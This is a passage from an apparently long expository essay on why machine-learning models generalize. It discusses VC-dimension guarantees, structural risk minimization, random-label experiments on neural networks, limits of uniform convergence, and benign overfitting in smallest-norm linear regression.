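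Unlike description length, capacity does not depend on the choice of language. A set of functions produces the same labelings of the same inputs no matter how people describe it, so its VC dimension stays the same. But this does not settle which set to use. When Norton replaced x with arcsin x, the polynomials in the new variable formed a different class from the polynomials in the old one, and the theorem does not favor either class.

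### A guarantee relative to the class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, despite the apparent conflict. The theorem implies that every rule for learning from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. But in their view many standard algorithms are model-dependent, meaning that each application requires a model class as well as data. Empirical risk minimization with one particular class is a data-only rule, so the theorem applies to it. The general method, which accepts any suitable class, can still have a model-relative justification, which is a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best function in the class it is given.

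Suppose all 1,024 messages are equally likely, and a message is spam exactly when it has an odd number of the ten features. Each of the 20 one-feature rules is then wrong half the time. Empirical risk minimization still satisfies the guarantee, because the rule it returns is as good as any other in the class, but the resulting filter is useless. With 1,000 examples, however, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the training error will very probably be at least 44 percent, and the user will see from this that the class was a bad choice.

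Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, objected in 1999 that such results give no guidance on which class to choose before seeing the data. Sterkenburg agrees, and places his argument in a pragmatist tradition that includes Charles Peirce and Isaac Levi. In this tradition, inquiry starts from beliefs that nobody currently doubts, and the interesting question is how to improve them. On this view, a learning method needs to make good use of its assumptions, and whether those assumptions can be defended is a separate question.

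This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks the no-free-lunch theorem leaves all learning methods equally unjustified. It is less helpful to someone who asks why a particular filter will be right, because a filter can be nearly the best in its class and still be wrong half the time. The "what you see is what you get" guarantee is more useful here. If a small class, chosen in advance, turns out to contain a function with a low training error, that is evidence that the class was a good one. This evidence depends on the i.i.d. assumption but not on any theory of email. With a very large class, a low training error would have been easy to get whatever the truth was.

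### Trading fit for simplicity

People often know too little about a problem to commit to a small class. Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, lets them start with a large one and divide it into a sequence of subclasses H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each of finite VC dimension. They could, for example, sort polynomial curves by degree. They also give each subclass a weight wₙ, with the weights adding up to at most 1, which determines its share of the permitted failure probability. The method then picks the function that minimizes

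training error + c√((dₙ + ln(1/wₙ) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where dₙ is the VC dimension of the first subclass that contains the function and c is a constant. The second term is a penalty that grows with capacity. It is the margin by which true risk could exceed training error, so the method minimizes an upper limit on true risk.

For example, suppose H₁ has 2^20 functions, H₂ has 2^500 functions including all of H₁, and the two classes have equal weights. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalties are 3.0 and 13.2 percentage points. If the best training error is 8 percent in H₁ and 1 percent in H₂, the totals are 11.0 and 14.2 percent, and the method picks the function from H₁ despite its worse fit. If the best training error in H₁ is instead 15 percent, the method picks from H₂.

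Weight decay has the same general form, but designers do not usually derive its strength from such a bound, because the bounds are loose: they have to hold even for the worst possible distribution. Sterkenburg does not say how far his argument covers other common techniques, such as stopping training early.

Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco challenged the value of such penalties in 2022. As Sterkenburg describes their result, they took a simple class and a complex one with no functions in common, and compared structural risk minimization with plain empirical risk minimization on the two combined. They derived an upper limit on how many examples each method needs before it probably picks a function from the right class. The limit is lower for the penalized method if the true function is in the simple class, and lower for the plain method if it is in the complex class. This seems to imply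 that preferring simplicity helps only when the true function is simple.

Sterkenburg replies that an upper limit does not determine which method is faster in any particular case. His main answer is that the penalty's possible gains are much larger than its possible losses, an idea called "luckiness" that he adapts from Grünwald's work on minimum description length. In the example above, empirical risk minimization on all of H₂ has a margin of 13.2 percentage points whatever function it picks. Adding the penalty reduces this to 3.0 points for a function from H₁ and increases it by about a hundredth of a point for any other function. Sterkenburg also considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. By his formula, the penalized method has the smaller margin for 95 of them. Its margin is about 44 percent smaller for the class of dimension 25 and about 2 percent larger for the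 class of dimension 100.

People use structural risk minimization because the margin for the whole class is too wide to be useful, but if they are unlucky, they still have that wide margin. Sterkenburg answers that they will usually know when they have been unlucky. If the method picks a function from an early subclass, the margin is narrow, so they can tell from the training error whether the function is any good. Picking from a late subclass despite the heavy penalty suggests that the sequence did not suit the problem, and they can choose another. He admits that this last step is informal.

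Norton's objection, which follows from his material theory of induction, is more fundamental. He argues in his 2021 book that fitting curves by increasing complexity requires that the variable be suitably chosen, that the errors in the data behave as assumed, and that the curves people try first correspond to stronger or more probable processes. If he is right, structural risk minimization works only to the extent that its sequence of classes matches the facts.

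Sterkenburg answers with Grünwald's remark that a strategy cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". Preferring simple classes while data are scarce can be clever even if the truth is complex. One reason is that, if the sequence of classes eventually approximates every function, structural risk minimization approaches the lowest possible true risk as data accumulate, however complex the truth. He doesn't rely on this result, because the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. When the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even a method that memorizes its training examples and answers "not spam" to everything else has the same property. He relies instead on the guarantees for a fixed amount of data, together with luckiness.

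Sterkenburg and Norton both seem to be partly right. The penalty does little harm whatever the facts are, which supports Sterkenburg's claim that using one is good method and not a disguised belief about the world. But how often it helps depends on how often an early subclass contains a good function, which depends on the domain, as Norton says. The arithmetic would be the same if H₁ contained a million bizarre rules for sorting email. People expect rules about links and unknown senders to work better because of what they know about spam.

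### Reading the guarantee after the data

All these guarantees give probabilities that apply before the sample is drawn. A δ of 0.05 means that at least 95 percent of samples are representative, not that a particular learned function with a training error of 2 percent has a 95 percent chance of a true risk below 5 percent. Suppose someone knows that the labels came from coin tosses, so every filter has a true risk of 50 percent. If a filter from the class of 2^20 functions then has a training error of 2 percent, they should conclude that the sample was one of the rare unrepresentative ones. The guarantee is still true, but it gives no support to that filter.

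The formula holds only if people choose the class independently of the data. Suppose someone sees 10,000 labeled messages, writes a filter that stores those labels and answers at random on any other message, and then declares a class containing only this filter. Its training error is zero and the formula for one function gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, which is far too low for a filter that guesses on new messages. For the same reason, someone who tries many sequences of classes on the same data until one looks good can no longer use the original margin. Anyone who follows the advice to go back and choose another sequence therefore needs to collect new data or allow for all the attempts in advance.

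Moving from a sound guarantee to a belief about one learned function requires a further step, and Sterkenburg mentions two that statisticians have proposed. One, following Ronald Fisher, is to reason that either the training error is close to the true risk or something exceptional has happened, and to set the exceptional case aside. The other, following Jerzy Neyman, is to adopt a policy of always acting as if the two are close, which will be wrong in only a small share of cases over the long run. Fisher's reasoning would go wrong in the coin-toss example, where the exceptional case is the only possible one. Neyman's reasoning supports the policy but provides little support for a belief about the filter at hand. Sterkenburg goes no further and accepts that such guarantees provide a justification, which is reasonable for a learning method or a regularization principle but not for one particular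 function.

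## Random labels and the loss of the guarantee

The full model class of a large network has far too much capacity for a useful guarantee. But gradient descent may never reach most of the functions the weights can express. If the functions it does reach form a simple "effective" class, the guarantee could still explain why networks predict well. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility in their 2016 paper, which they updated in 2021.

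### Training on meaningless labels

The researchers used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with 1,281,167 training and 50,000 test images. They trained networks on the correct labels and also on a copy of the data in which every training image had a random label. Random labels have no relation to the images, so no function can predict them for new images better than chance, which is 10 percent accuracy for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent for ImageNet.

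For CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two well-known image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image. A fully connected network has no such built-in treatment of images. Without explicit regularization, the accuracies in percent were as follows:

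| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

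On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network learned 95.20 percent of more than a million random labels and scored 0.11 percent on the test images. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also scrambled the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image in a different way, or replaced the images with pure noise, and the networks still fitted the training data perfectly. The networks began fitting these images sooner than they did with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same category do.

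Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why these results rule out a simple effective class. With random labels, every function has a true risk of 90 percent. If the class were simple enough to keep training error within 5 percentage points of true risk on the CIFAR-10 training set, the training error would very probably have been at least 85 percent. It was close to zero for all four networks. One random labeling is good evidence, even though 10^50,000 labelings are possible, because if training could fit only one labeling in a thousand, it would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting a random one.

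Capacity also doesn't explain why some of these networks predict better than others. Inception and the three-layer network have similar numbers of weights, and both fit true and random labels perfectly, but Inception is 33 percentage points more accurate on new photographs.

### Switching the regularizers off

Another possibility is that explicit regularizers keep the networks simple when they train on real labels. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay and two other common techniques. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. These are the results for Inception on ImageNet, again in percent:

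| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 |

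Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for good generalization. The network still classified 59.80 percent of new images correctly without it, about 600 times the rate of guessing, so it is not necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because the network learned most of the random labels even with dropout and weight decay. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks fitted random labels perfectly, but AlexNet's training failed to converge on them.

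The first half of this conclusion holds only if "good" means much better than chance. Without regularizers, the ImageNet network had a generalization gap of about 40 percentage points, compared with 14 points with all three on. A 40-point gap is too large for a user who needs training accuracy to be a reliable guide to test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence because the regularizers made little difference. Weight decay alone raised Inception's test accuracy by 0.28 points, and random cropping alone raised it by 3.56 points.

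Augmentation helped more than weight decay on both collections. It relies on a fact about photographs, that a cropped picture of a cat is usually still a picture of a cat. Its advantage therefore fits Norton's view that inductive inferences succeed because of facts about their subject.

### Perfect fit to noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks learned the remaining signal and memorized the rest, so they reached zero training error at every level of corruption, but their test error rose steadily toward 90 percent as more labels were randomized.

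Noise of this kind creates a problem for the guarantee even when a network predicts almost as well as possible. Suppose 10 percent of all spam labels are wrong in a way nobody can predict. The best possible filter then disagrees with 10 percent of new labels, so its true risk is 0.1. A filter that fits its training labels perfectly has a training error of zero and a true risk of at least 0.1, so its generalization gap is at least 0.1, however many messages it was trained on. The filter's true risk could be 0.105, which is nearly optimal, but its training error would still be a misleading estimate of that risk.

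Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap are vacuous in such cases. That seems slightly too strong, since a proof that this filter's gap is at most 0.11 would be very informative. But the range of useful bounds narrows as noise increases. If 45 percent of the labels were wrong, a useful bound would have to fall between 0.45 and 0.5, because guessing has an error rate of 0.5. Uniform convergence also requires the gap to approach zero as data accumulate, which cannot happen if the filter keeps fitting the noise.

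### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a related pattern, known as "double descent". As a model gains parameters, its test error on a fixed problem often falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. With still more parameters, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues found this pattern in neural networks, decision trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression. Physicists and computer scientists had described the effect as early as 1989.

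*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) disputes the seemingly direct evidence from double descent that simplicity stops mattering once a model is large enough, though only for the methods other than neural networks. A decision tree sorts inputs into final groups called leaves, and with 10,000 training images it can have at most 10,000 leaves. To add parameters beyond that point, Belkin's group averaged several full-size trees. The horizontal axis of their graph therefore shows the number of leaves at first and the number of trees later, and the second descent begins exactly where the axis switches from leaves to trees.

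Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adding leaves with the number of trees fixed made the error either follow the classical curve or fall steadily, while adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered it. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

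Their analysis of linear regression is similar. When there were more features than examples, Belkin's group chose the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Curth and colleagues show that with n examples this amounts to fitting only n coefficients, however many features there are. Adding features improves the directions in the data that those coefficients apply to. Curth and colleagues also propose a measure of the effective number of parameters a model uses on new inputs, and this number stops growing past the threshold. The double descent curves become ordinary U-shaped curves when plotted against this measure.

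This is convincing evidence that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, but the experiments do not cover deep networks. The new measure also does not restore the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on how many labelings a class can produce, and a linear model with enough independent features can still produce any labeling of its training examples.

### Bounds that grow with the data

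The random-label experiment leaves open one version of the effective-class idea. Perhaps training can reach a huge number of functions overall, but only a few when the data are real photographs with real labels. After 2016 many researchers tried to prove bounds based on this idea, usually by replacing the number of weights with some measure of how large the weights are.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until 99 percent of the training images were classified correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell with the number of examples m roughly as m^−0.43. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and two well-known bounds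 grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds scaled better with m when each update used a larger batch of examples.

Better bounds might correct this, so Nagarajan and Kolter also looked for a limit on every uniform convergence bound. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative features and very many features of pure random noise. After one step of gradient descent, the informative features contribute 4 points toward the correct answer for every input. The noise features add about 32 more on a training example, because the weights have stored its noise. They contribute a random amount on a new example, usually between −2 and 2 if there are a thousand noise features per training example. The classifier therefore gets nearly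 every new example right.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, however, makes the stored noise contribute −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set was exactly as probable as the original. Uniform convergence permits excluding a small share of unrepresentative data sets, but the excluded data sets must be the same for every function in the class. There are too many reversed data sets to exclude, so the best uniform convergence bound is close to 1, even when the class contains only functions that gradient descent picks on this problem and whose true risk is almost zero.

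They found the same effect in a neural network that learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points, which rarely affect predictions but prevent uniform convergence.

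This result is consistent with the fundamental theorem. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. The result applies only to bounds that control the difference between training error and true risk in both directions, as existing techniques do. It leaves open whether uniform convergence can explain generalization in networks trained with explicit regularization.

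### Replies on behalf of the older theory

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that the theory can still do part of the work. They compare the learned function h with a surrogate Q, a similar function that fits the training data less closely. On average over samples, the generalization gap of h is the sum of

- the true risk of h minus the true risk of Q,
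- the generalization gap of Q, and
- the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

In the spam example, let Q be a filter that ignores the wrong labels and whose true risk and training error are both 10 percent. If h has a true risk of 10.5 percent and no training error, the three terms are 0.5, 0 and 10 percentage points. Uniform convergence can account for the second term if Q comes from a simple class. Negrea and colleagues do this for linear regression with more features than examples, where Q is the smallest-norm fit to the same data without the noise.

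They also prove that no class likely to contain h itself has the uniform convergence property in that problem, so they agree with Nagarajan and Kolter about the learned function. Without another reason to think that fitting the noise does little harm, the defense does not explain why h predicts well. It is also of limited use to someone deciding whether to trust h, because constructing this Q requires noise-free labels, which nobody has.

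In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson accepts that VC dimension cannot explain these effects but argues that other frameworks, some of them decades old, already do. Their bounds work like structural risk minimization with a single function in each subclass. Researchers assign each function a weight before seeing the data, and functions with more weight get a smaller penalty, so the bound does not depend on the size of the whole class. If functions with shorter descriptions get more weight, a network that compresses to a small file can have a useful bound. Wilson cites a bound for a network with millions of parameters that limits its error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent probability.

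Such bounds do distinguish real from random labels. Whatever weights people choose in advance, a function that fits 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels will almost certainly have a weight of around 10^−50,000 or less, which makes the penalty exceed 1. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for fitting functions, reproduces the results with partly random labels. It fits every altered label, and its predictions get gradually worse as more labels change.

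Wilson seems right that none of this is peculiar to neural networks, and the 16.6 percent bound shows that some trained networks can have a real guarantee under the i.i.d. assumption alone. But Nagarajan and Kolter give examples in which bounds from PAC-Bayes, the main framework Wilson relies on, are nearly vacuous. Such a bound can support one network while giving no useful information about another that predicts just as well.

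### Which methods can have tight bounds

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that this limitation is unavoidable for any formula that estimates true risk from only the training set, the learned function and the model class. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such formula is off by about 1/8 or more for many combinations of algorithm and distribution.

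The earlier spam filter example suggests where a figure like 1/8 could come from. Suppose all 1,024 messages are equally likely, the class contains every possible rule, and 512 messages have labels. A learned function that fits those labels might classify all the other messages correctly, for a true risk of 0, or only half of them, for a true risk of 1/4. The formula has the same inputs in both cases, so it gives the same value, which must differ from the true risk by at least 1/8 in one of them.

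Knowing the algorithm can make its true risk easier to estimate. If it ignores the data and always returns the same function, for example, its training error is an excellent estimate. But Gastpar and colleagues show a trade-off between how much an algorithm can learn and how accurately its true risk can be estimated. One of their examples uses parity rules, such as "spam if an odd number of these features are present". If an algorithm learns a suitable subset of these rules, no estimate of its true risk from the training data is always accurate to within 1/4. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the algorithm may be right on every input or wrong on half of them, and the training results are not always enough to tell which. A separate validation set avoids this problem, but Gastpar and colleagues note that it measures success without explaining it.

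A follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), shows that, for a given collection of distributions, algorithms with inductive biases that make them unstable do not have tight bounds, while algorithms with a sufficiently stable loss do. The strictest version of stability, uniform stability, requires that removing any one training example barely changes the expected loss on any input, whatever the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that uniform stability can give guarantees without uniform convergence and favors no particular form of hypothesis. But the networks that memorized random labels cannot be uniformly stable, because the gap between their training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points. Any stability that explains their success on photographs must therefore hold on some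 data and not on others, and people need knowledge of the domain to say which data they expect.

### What follows when the condition fails

A network of fixed size has finite capacity, so uniform convergence would provide a guarantee with enough data, but for the networks in these experiments the guarantee is vacuous. This removes one reason to trust the functions they learned, but it does not show that those functions are unjustified or that they predict badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a complex hypothesis class may work well on a restricted set of distributions that suit it. Spelda and Stritecky accept that uniform convergence is unavailable here and look for a justification in facts about the domain instead.

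The random-label experiment rules out some justifications. The same architecture, training method and settings produced one function that was right about 86 percent of new photographs and another that did no better than chance, both with perfect training scores. Even together, these shared features cannot fully justify trusting the first function, so the justification must also involve something that differs between the two cases. In their 2021 update, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test for any proposed measure of generalization. A measure that has the same value for real and random labels cannot explain why only one of the functions predicts well.

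## The smallest-norm fit in linear regression

To explain why some perfect fits predict well, researchers need to know which fit training produces and which properties of the data make it a good one. They can prove the answers to both questions for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features.

### Why training ends at the smallest weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (2, 1) and the target 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). Gradient descent started at (0, 0) converges to (2, 1). The squared error is (5 − 2w₁ − w₂)², and its gradient is −2(5 − 2w₁ − w₂) times the input, so every update adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the weights. The weights therefore stay a multiple of (2, 1), and the only such multiple that fits perfectly is (2, 1). With a step size of 0.05,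 the weights move to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875), and the remaining error halves each time.

This is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm, where the norm is the length √(w₁² + w₂²). The three fits above have norms of 2.5, 5 and about 2.24. The same holds for any number of examples and features. Every update is a combination of the training inputs, so the final weights ŵ are too. Any other perfect fit makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so the difference u between it and ŵ is perpendicular to them, and therefore to ŵ. By Pythagoras, the other fit has squared norm |ŵ|² + |u|², which is larger than |ŵ|². For example, (2.5, 0) is (2, 1) plus (0.5, −1), and its squared norm is 5 + 1.25 = 6.25.

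Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, notes that the argument covers any training method that reaches a perfect fit using only combinations of the inputs. Batch size therefore doesn't affect the result, and neither does the choice of loss, as long as the loss is zero for exactly one prediction per example. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, add that weight decay approaches the same fit as its strength λ shrinks to zero. With λ = 0.1, the weights in the example are (1.96, 0.98). If gradient descent starts somewhere else, it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. A model that starts at (0, 5) already fits the data, so training doesn't change it.

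### The same data in different units

Like weight decay, the smallest-norm fit depends on the units of the features. If someone records the second feature in a unit ten times smaller, the training input becomes (2, 10), and the smallest-norm fit becomes (2, 10) × 5/104, or about (0.10, 0.48). For a new input of (1, 0), the prediction falls from 2 to about 0.10. For an input of (0, 1) in the old units, it rises from 1 to about 4.8. Both models fit the training example perfectly, and the change of unit added no information to it.

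When there are enough examples to determine all the weights, changing the units changes the weights of the least-squares fit but not its predictions. With fewer examples than weights, the predictions of the smallest-norm fit depend partly on the units, so anyone who relies on that fit also needs a reason for choosing those units.

The way a designer writes the model has a similar effect. Suppose the weights are squares, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂ in very small steps from very small starting values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that training then finds the nonnegative perfect fit with the smallest sum of weights instead of the smallest norm. In the original units that fit is (2.5, 0), which predicts 2.5 for the input (1, 0) and ignores the second feature. This happens because each weight grows in proportion to its size, and the first grows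 at twice the rate of the second, so it is far larger by the time the model fits the data.

A good description can help a great deal. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* compares polynomials on three curve-fitting problems with training sets of various sizes. One has degree 15 and a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalized more heavily. It predicted as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15. This penalty is equivalent to measuring xʲ in a unit that grows with j and then using the ordinary norm. Wilson calls the usual equal penalty on all coefficients a bad prior for polynomials, but only knowledge of the curves can justify expecting low powers to matter more. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise count the choice of parametrization as part of the inductive bias.

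### When fitting the noise does no harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019; published in *PNAS* in 2020) proves under what conditions the smallest-norm fit predicts almost as well as the best linear rule, even though its weights absorb all the noise in the training targets.

They assume that each target is w*·x plus noise, where w* is the best weight vector and the noise averages zero for every input. With n training inputs as the rows of a table X and their targets in a list y, the smallest-norm fit is

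ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Its excess risk is its expected squared error on a new example minus that of w*.

The theorem depends on the covariance of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. For any covariance, there are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, with variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on. After setting aside the k strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks of the rest:

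rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and both are close to 1 if one of them has nearly all the variance. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least b times n, where b is a constant greater than 1. This number separates the strong directions from the weak ones.

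Unless k* is too large a share of n, the noise adds an expected excess risk of about

noise variance × (k*/n + n/Rₖ*),

up to constant factors. If k* is too large, the excess risk is at least a fixed share of the noise variance. There is also an error from estimating w* on limited data, which is at most about |w*|²v₁√(r₀/n) when n is large. If v₁ is 1 and |w*| stays bounded, the excess risk therefore vanishes as data accumulate when three ratios go to zero:

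- r₀/n, so the total variance of the inputs is small compared with the number of examples;
- k*/n, so there are few strong directions;
- n/Rₖ*, so there are far more weak directions than examples, and no small group of them dominates.

Suppose there are n = 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and a million with variance 0.00001. Then r₀ is 20, k* is 10 (for any b up to 1,000) and R₁₀ is a million. The ratios r₀/n, k*/n and n/R₁₀ are therefore 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001.

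The weak directions absorb the noise because the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular. Their inner product is a sum of a million small random products that mostly cancel, so it is typically about 0.01, while the squared length of each weak part is about 10. Training can therefore store each example's noise along that example's own weak part. The stored noise accounts for the whole error on that training example but shifts the prediction for a new input by only about 3 percent of the noise's standard deviation.

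The weak directions also shrink the ten strong weights, as weight decay would with λ equal to the total variance of the weak directions, which is 10. With 1,000 examples, the shrinkage is about 1 percent. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this effect "self-induced regularization" and distinguish it from the implicit bias of gradient descent because it comes from the covariance of the data.

If the same total variance were spread over only 1,000 weak directions, rₖ would never exceed the number of examples. By the theorem, the excess risk would then be at least a fixed share of the noise variance. The model would have 1,010 weights for 1,000 examples, so it would be close to the interpolation threshold, where double descent curves peak.

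Having infinitely many directions does not guarantee benign overfitting either. For a fixed covariance with variances proportional to 1/(kᵃ lnᵝ(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if a is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Variances proportional to 1/k², for example, fall too fast. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n, the number of examples. Even variances that fall exponentially then allow it, provided that every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance, and that the total extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues consider the finite case more typical.

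In the example, the norm also passes Zhang and colleagues' test, which requires a measure to differ between real and random labels. Suppose the true rule has a weight of 1 on one strong direction, and the noise variance is 0.1. The smallest-norm fit then has a norm of about 3.3. Replacing the targets with random numbers of the same overall variance raises the norm to about 10, because the weak directions have to store all of the targets' variation. But the change of units shows that norms are comparable only within one description.

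### A simple part and a spiky part

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin find the same structure in every case of benign overfitting they review. The learned function is a sum, f̂ = f̂₀ + Δ, where f̂₀ is a simple part that predicts well and Δ is a "spiky" part that fits the noise but hardly affects new predictions. In the example above, f̂₀ uses the ten strong directions and Δ uses the million weak ones.

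The structure is easier to picture in an older method, which predicts by averaging the targets of nearby examples. If an example's weight grows without limit as the distance to it shrinks to zero, the curve passes through every noisy target. Elsewhere it stays close to an ordinary smooth average. With suitable settings, such a method learns smooth functions at the best possible rate. The width of the neighborhood determines how well it predicts, but the training error is zero at every width, so it can't be used to tell whether the width is right.

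Adding a narrow spike at each training point can turn almost any predictor into a perfect fit. A perfect fit alone is therefore no evidence for the function between those points, and any reason to trust f̂ must be a reason to trust f̂₀. The survey argues, much as Negrea and colleagues do, that uniform convergence can give such a reason, because f̂₀ comes from a simple enough class. In linear regression, though, nobody chooses that class in advance. The covariance determines which directions are strong, so a good result also depends on whether those are the ones that matter for the target.

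### What the target has to be like

Suppose the target in the example depends only on one of the million weak directions. The smallest-norm fit then recovers about 0.1 percent of the true weight and treats the rest of the signal as noise. The theorem accounts for this through |w*|². A weak direction needs a weight of about 316 to affect the target as much as a strong direction with a weight of 1, which makes |w*|² about 100,000 and the bound useless.

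*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves a version for any norm, not only the Euclidean one. If the inputs split suitably into a strong and a weak part, the expected squared error of the smallest-norm fit is at most slightly more than

(σ + |w*|s/√n)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s measures the typical size of the weak part. In the example, s/√n is 0.1. With σ = 1 and |w*| = 1, the limit is about 1.21, compared with 1 for the best possible rule. Since the theorem covers every norm, it gives no general reason to prefer one of them. A norm is useful for a particular problem if the true weights are small by that norm and the weak part of the inputs is small by a matching measure.

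Changing the units also changes the covariance, so overfitting can be benign in one set of units and harmful in another. If the directions in the example are separate features, the usual precaution of rescaling them to equal variance ruins the fit. The data then have 1,000,010 equally strong directions and only 1,000 examples, so the fit recovers on average about 0.1 percent of each true weight, including the weights on the ten directions that used to be strong.

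Shamir shows that the assumption of a linear target is just as important. To fit an error of size e along a weak part with squared length L, the model must increase its squared norm by about e²/L. The smallest-norm fit therefore gives less weight to errors on examples with long weak parts. This uneven weighting does no harm in the long run if the average target is a linear function of the strong features, but otherwise it can lead to the wrong coefficients.

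In one of Shamir's examples, x₁ is uniformly distributed over an interval such as −1 to 1, and the target is the exponential of x₁. The other features are random, but their total variance for each example equals that example's target. The best linear rule gives x₁ a weight of about 1.10, while the smallest-norm fit gives it a weight that approaches 0. The smallest-norm fit matches every training target exactly but predicts almost 0 for every new input. Its expected squared error is about 1.81, compared with 1.41 for the best linear rule. This example's covariance is of the kind that favors benign overfitting. Shamir adds that exactly linear targets are the exception in practice.

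His most general observation is that benign overfitting on one problem can rule it out on another. A perfect fit has zero training loss whether the designer measures squared or absolute error, so training with either loss ends at the same smallest-norm weights. But the best prediction can depend on the loss. Suppose the target is 1 in 90 percent of cases and 11 in the rest, and nobody can predict which. Predicting the mean, 2, minimizes average squared error, while predicting the median, 1, minimizes average absolute error. With enough weak features, the smallest-norm fit approaches 2. It is then nearly optimal by squared error, but its average absolute error is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for predicting the median.

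Classification tolerates more error in the fitted scores than regression does, since only the sign of the score matters. Gradient descent with the usual losses approaches the max-margin rule, which has the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a fixed margin. Shamir proves that when a linear rule separates the classes except for some mislabeled examples, overfitting is benign for almost any distribution of the strong features, at least at some positive rate of mislabeling. Under stronger assumptions, it is benign at any rate below one half.

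### What the theorem justifies

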